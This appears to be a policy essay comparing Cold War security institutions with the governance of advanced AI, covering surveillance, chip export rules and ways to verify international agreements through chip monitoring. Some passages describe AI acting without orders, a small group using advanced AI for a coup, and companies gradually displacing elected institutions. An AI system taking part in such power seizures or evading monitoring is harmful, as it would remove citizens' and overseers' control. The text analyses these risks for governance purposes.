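The word "lawful" also matters, since a secret court once accepted the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records as lawful. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK cooperated secretly, but Anthropic refused openly and went to court, so this time citizens know what the argument is about. But a company's terms of use are a weak protection against surveillance, because the government can turn to a competitor with fewer objections. Congress could settle the question for all suppliers with a law.

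### Five Cold War costs and their AI counterparts

| Cold War cost | Nearest AI counterpart | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Classification of AI research | Proposed, though companies keep many of their own secrets |
| Standing establishment | The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task force | Present on a small scale |
| Surveillance | Watching researchers and users for dangerous work | No general government program |
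| Executive control | Export licenses, the Anthropic designation, and a reporting duty announced without a new law | Present |
| Closed sites | Isolated data centers with closely watched staff | Proposed |

The surveillance row covers only surveillance meant to make AI safer. Federal agencies also use AI to watch people for other reasons, and Democrats in Congress plan to investigate that use, according to Lau and colleagues.

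Closed sites might not work well. Katzke and Futerman warn that cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would be expensive and could drive away the best researchers. Gathering the work in one place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Executive control has gone furthest because presidents already had the power to license exports and exclude suppliers. The arrangements made since September rest mostly on presidential decisions and company promises, so the next president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. The expansion of executive power is therefore less likely to become permanent than it was after the National Security Act of 1947, which had no end date.

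The rules in force are still light. Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that bills requiring audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems have not become law. The states have done more. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These duties fall on companies and make some information public, so they look more like ordinary safety regulation than the Cold War security state.

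But light rules aren't necessarily safer for liberty. If a serious AI disaster happened now, the president would have to rely mainly on broad older powers such as the Defense Production Act, which Congress did not write with AI in mind. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some of them want a law that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Passing such a law before an emergency would give Congress time to debate its limits and set an end date.

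## Where the nuclear comparison fails for advanced AI

Much of the advice available to anyone writing such a law comes from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use that history to draw lessons for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- how scientists and governments first handle a powerful new technology, as they did between the discovery of fission and the Baruch Plan
- rivalry between great powers, including arms races and deterrence
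- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a favorite model
- safety rules at home, based on those for nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear weapons. AI has uses across the economy, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the danger, and nobody can predict how fast it will change. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that people can learn from where the comparison fails. For example, many writers have proposed an "IAEA for AI", but others object that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that inspectors can't count software the way they count uranium. Partly for such reasons, several researchers now propose controlling chips instead.

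This defense of the comparison is sensible but hard to test. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to give advice, so writers who found nothing useful in it are missing from her sample. Her four areas also mostly leave out how security institutions affect domestic politics. Assessing those effects means asking whether each difference between nuclear weapons and AI would make security more or less damaging to domestic politics than it was in the Cold War.

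### Which way each difference pushes

The American government could guard all its plutonium without learning anything about private lives, because nobody kept any at home. Ordinary people use AI to write letters, ask about symptoms and do their jobs. Rules about who may use it, and for what, would intrude on all of these activities, so the harm to political order would be greater. But users would also resist losing something they rely on, whereas few people outside the laboratories noticed a loss when Congress made atomic data secret in 1946.

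Private development probably does less damage to political order as long as several companies compete. A firm that made missiles during the Cold War had few customers besides the Pentagon, whereas an AI company has many others and can more easily refuse a government contract. But one company could become too powerful itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how companies might use their most capable systems internally, begin advising governments with them, and gradually replace elected institutions in making decisions. Companies also store their users' conversations, so a government doesn't have to collect them itself.

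Controlling AI could intrude on more people than controlling nuclear weapons did, because AI models are easier to copy. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. A thief who stole bomb plans still had to build the bomb, whereas one who steals a model's weights has the finished product, although running it for many users takes a lot of chips. If a dangerous model's weights became public, a government that wanted to prevent all misuse would have to watch individual computers, much as Bostrom imagined for an easily made nuclear bomb. Guarding the weights before they became public would intrude on far fewer people.

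Chips and electricity, however, make advanced AI development easier to monitor. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and large data centers use enough power for outsiders to notice. A government can therefore focus its monitoring on a limited number of buildings. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) goes further and claims that intelligence agencies could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. That is doubtful, because companies also train and run commercial products in very large data centers. Among other signs, the paper suggests watching researchers' movements, which would mean spying on scientists.

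Another difference is that AI might cause harm that nobody ordered. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear weapons need human operators, while superintelligence would act by itself. Nuclear deterrence targeted a few leaders in Moscow who could weigh the consequences, and it required little of most Americans. A threat of retaliation can't restrain a system that acts without orders, and it may do little to restrain developers who don't expect the harm. Governments would have to rely on testing, licensing and inspection before anything goes wrong, and these measures would affect more people than deterrence did. Governments can still try to deter each other from reckless projects, as in the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction.

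This difference makes AI less of a threat to political order in one respect. Officials can restart a data center the day after shutting it down, whereas they can't recall a launched missile, which weakens the case for anything like nuclear monarchy. A false alarm would usually cost money instead of lives, and several people could share the power to order a shutdown, provided a dangerous system left them enough time to consult each other.

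AI also has no agreed threshold like a test explosion. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, which soon ended the argument over whether Moscow had the bomb. No single event would settle whether an AI system had become dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that even solid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations wouldn't show that the limit reduced the danger. Officials who can't say when a danger begins will also find it hard to say when it has ended, which makes emergency powers harder to limit. The missing threshold also makes treaties harder to reach. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar AI agreement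 is unlikely until the main powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means.

Finally, AI changes quickly. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, during which the United States began putting several warheads on each missile. Makrehchi thinks that treaties may be too slow for AI and that rules will have to keep pace with software. This favors presidents, who can act without waiting for a legislature. When the Commerce Department restricted remote access to AI chips in November 2026, it planned to put the rule into effect within days and take public comments afterward, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But a later president can undo such rules. The 2026 rule formally abolished a Biden administration rule from January 2025 that nobody had enforced.

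### Security agencies that need fewer people

The most important difference for political order is that AI could do much of the work of a security agency, which took large numbers of people during the Cold War. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Any of them could leak secrets, refuse an order, do the job badly or retire.

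*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which dependence on soldiers and police restrains governments. A government can't badly mistreat them, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, alone or as whole units. Automation would weaken both restraints. It might also make protest less effective, if a state could predict unrest and stop it early.

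A postal inspector, a former army captain and Edward Snowden were among the people who hindered several American programs. Even the 1971 burglary depended on the FBI keeping paper records in a small office for its agents to use.

Labor also limited how much an agency could read. The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters in twenty years, or about 50 per working day. If each letter had 400 words, that makes 100 million words. If an AI system can read a million words for a dollar, it could read them all and index the names for about $100. Most messages are now digital, so an agency also wouldn't need people to open envelopes.

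*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that governments watched people long before AI, but that AI greatly reduces the money and labor needed for mass surveillance. The information collected can also feed into predictive policing, which tries to identify likely offenders or crime locations. The FBI targeted Martin Luther King partly because of what he might do later, and software could make that kind of judgment about millions of people.

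Enforcement is harder to automate than surveillance. Software can freeze a bank account, deny a permit or disconnect a phone, but someone still has to make an arrest. For now, then, AI is more likely to replace the people in government who might expose a program than those who might refuse to carry out violence. Replacing the second group would be worse. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, like Katzke and Futerman, warns that a small group with very advanced AI might then be able to carry out a coup.

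Human reluctance was a weak check on routine abuses and often took decades to work. Most employees of the security agencies did what their superiors wanted, and SHAMROCK ran for nearly thirty years without anyone telling the public. Reluctance mattered much more in extreme cases. In August 1991, KGB troops refused orders to storm the Russian parliament, whereas an automated force might have obeyed.

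Agencies that rely on AI would still need some people, and a few engineers with access to everything can reveal more than thousands of clerks who each see one file. Snowden took more documents than anyone could have carried out of an office in 1950. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. But the Pentagon has treated possible refusals by Claude as a security risk, and a government that controlled a model's training could train it not to refuse. A country that wants its AI systems to refuse some orders will need a law specifying which ones and who decides.

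### AI as an inspector

AI could also make security agencies easier to supervise. Human auditors often have time to check only samples, but an AI auditor could check every search the FBI makes for an American's messages and send the doubtful ones to a judge, without any person reading the rest. AI could also help agencies review old secrets for release, which has always required many staff.

The benefit for treaties could be larger. Baker and colleagues propose that monitoring software analyze a data center's records confidentially, so a rival government can learn whether the other side kept to the rules without seeing its models or data. If that worked, it would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

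An agency can start using AI for surveillance as soon as it has data and money, but an outside auditor first needs a legal right to see the records. The auditor must also be sure that the agency hasn't hidden files or tampered with the auditing system. This is a serious concern, since the heads of the CIA and FBI lied to Nixon in writing about opening mail. Without new laws, automation is likely to strengthen surveillance sooner than supervision.

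### Inspecting reactors and inspecting data centers

Chip monitoring shows how much depends on the design of a system. A nuclear inspection is a useful starting point. For a power reactor under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it goes roughly like this:

1. The government declares the reactor's design and how much nuclear material it holds.
2. IAEA inspectors check the building against the design.
3. They count the fuel assemblies, then install seals and cameras.
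4. They return later to see whether the seals are intact and the numbers still add up.

At no point do the inspectors need to know who uses the electricity.

Parts of nuclear verification would work for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving each chip a unique identifier, counting the chips in a data center, and having the parties jointly monitor its entrances, with START inspections as a precedent. It estimates that counting could begin within a year and joint monitoring within two. Chips are easier to hide than reactor fuel because they emit no radiation, but a large cluster still needs a building and a lot of power.

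Counting tells inspectors less about chips than about fuel. Spent fuel keeps a physical record of what happened in the reactor, while the same chips can train a dangerous model one week and help students with homework the next. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the task in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of known chips are accurate, and that nobody is running large numbers of chips in secret. They describe six sources of evidence:

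- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence agencies.

They think each source could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. But the technical ones still need a lot of research, and their study is a working paper without formal peer review. The last three can start sooner but depend heavily on people willing to talk, which is one reason for a government to keep humans involved in its AI projects. Both governments would also have to trust the monitoring devices. Ding, another scholar in Hatz's review, found that sharing the more complex kinds of nuclear safety technology took close cooperation and a lot of trust.

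The United States has already begun monitoring chips for a different purpose, to keep them away from China. The November rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters are expected to keep records of how data centers check their customers, including who owns those customers.

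Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defense bill in early December 2026. The act, which is not yet law, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia had already said it would require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to install its tracking software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans to inspect some deliveries in person. Nvidia says the software can only read data and cannot change how a chip works. Informants could also help with enforcement. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay them 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from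 chip smugglers.

None of these measures requires anyone to read users' conversations. A broader system could, as this comparison shows:

| | Reactor inspection | Narrow chip monitoring | Broad chip monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | Plants with nuclear material | Owners of thousands of AI chips | Every cloud customer and AI user |
| What inspectors collect | Designs, fuel counts, camera images | Chip identity, location, number and power use | Customers' names, their data, and what they ask AI systems |
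| What it reveals about ordinary users | Nothing | Almost nothing, beyond how busy a service is | Health, work, opinions and contacts |
| What inspectors can do directly | Report a violation | Report a violation | Report people, cut off accounts or disable chips |

Some designs would fall in between. Rules that make data centers identify their corporate customers could reveal that a newspaper or campaign group rents chips, even if they reveal nothing about its readers or members. Devices that intercept data passing between chips could also expose users' conversations, unless software analyzed the data confidentially and passed on only the result.

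Broad monitoring of what people ask AI models might stop someone from using a rented model to plan a biological attack, which counting chips cannot do. A government could deal with that danger more narrowly by requiring companies to test and secure such models, and by asking a judge for access to a suspect's records. Broad monitoring would add little to an arms control treaty, because millions of private conversations contain almost no evidence of whether a rival is secretly training a larger model.

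A narrow system could widen over time. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer chips, officials will have to either lower the threshold and cover more companies or accept that the system will miss some dangerous models. The November rule covers hardware, but it already depends partly on how the hardware is used. It exempts chips used only for certain commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online stores, and a company has to file with the Commerce Department to claim the exemption.

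Baker and colleagues recognize the risk and suggest covering only very large amounts of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Those limits would be safer in a law or treaty than in a company's software settings. Congress could still widen such a law, as it did with Section 702, but the original version could forbid using the data for anything except checking chips.

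### The balance of the differences

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Political cost compared with the Cold War | What could reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people use AI for many purposes | Higher | Rules that cover the training of large models and leave everyday use alone |
| Private companies build it | Lower while they compete | One company or a single state project gets far ahead |
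| Software copies cheaply | Higher | Strong protection of dangerous models, or good defenses against misuse |
| Chips and power are scarce | Lower | Methods that need far fewer chips |
| Harm may come without an order | Higher for inspection, lower for one-person command | Systems that leave officials only minutes to react |
| No agreed threshold exists | Higher | Warning signs that the law defines in advance |
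| AI changes faster than treaties | Higher, though easier to undo | Agreements that let experts update technical limits |
| AI can do the work of security agencies | Much higher | Independent auditors with full access, and human approval for the use of force |

These are judgments about direction, and nobody can add them up into a single figure. The scarcity of chips is the main reason to think governments could control dangerous AI without watching everyone. If they choose to watch everyone anyway, automation makes that surveillance more dangerous.

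### Which Cold War lessons survive

The Cold War's lessons about how officials behave apply to AI better than its lessons about how the weapons worked. The FBI's search for "subversives" kept expanding because nobody had defined the word, and a search for "dangerous AI" could expand for the same reason. Secrecy hid the plutonium injections and the Kyshtym explosion from the people they harmed, and it could hide AI accidents too. An AI law can also have an end date, as Section 702 did.

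The test ban of 1963 covered the explosions that each country could detect from outside and left those that were hardest to detect for later. An agreement on AI could likewise begin with large data centers.

The Cold War gives much less support to the hope that deterrence will make close supervision unnecessary, because deterrence depended on a person deciding whether to attack. It also gives less reason to expect that abuses will eventually come out. The Church Committee could question the officials who had run the programs and read their memoranda to each other. If an AI system does the same work, investigators may find few witnesses and no memoranda, unless the law requires the agency to keep a complete record of the system's instructions and actions and to store a copy outside the agency's control.
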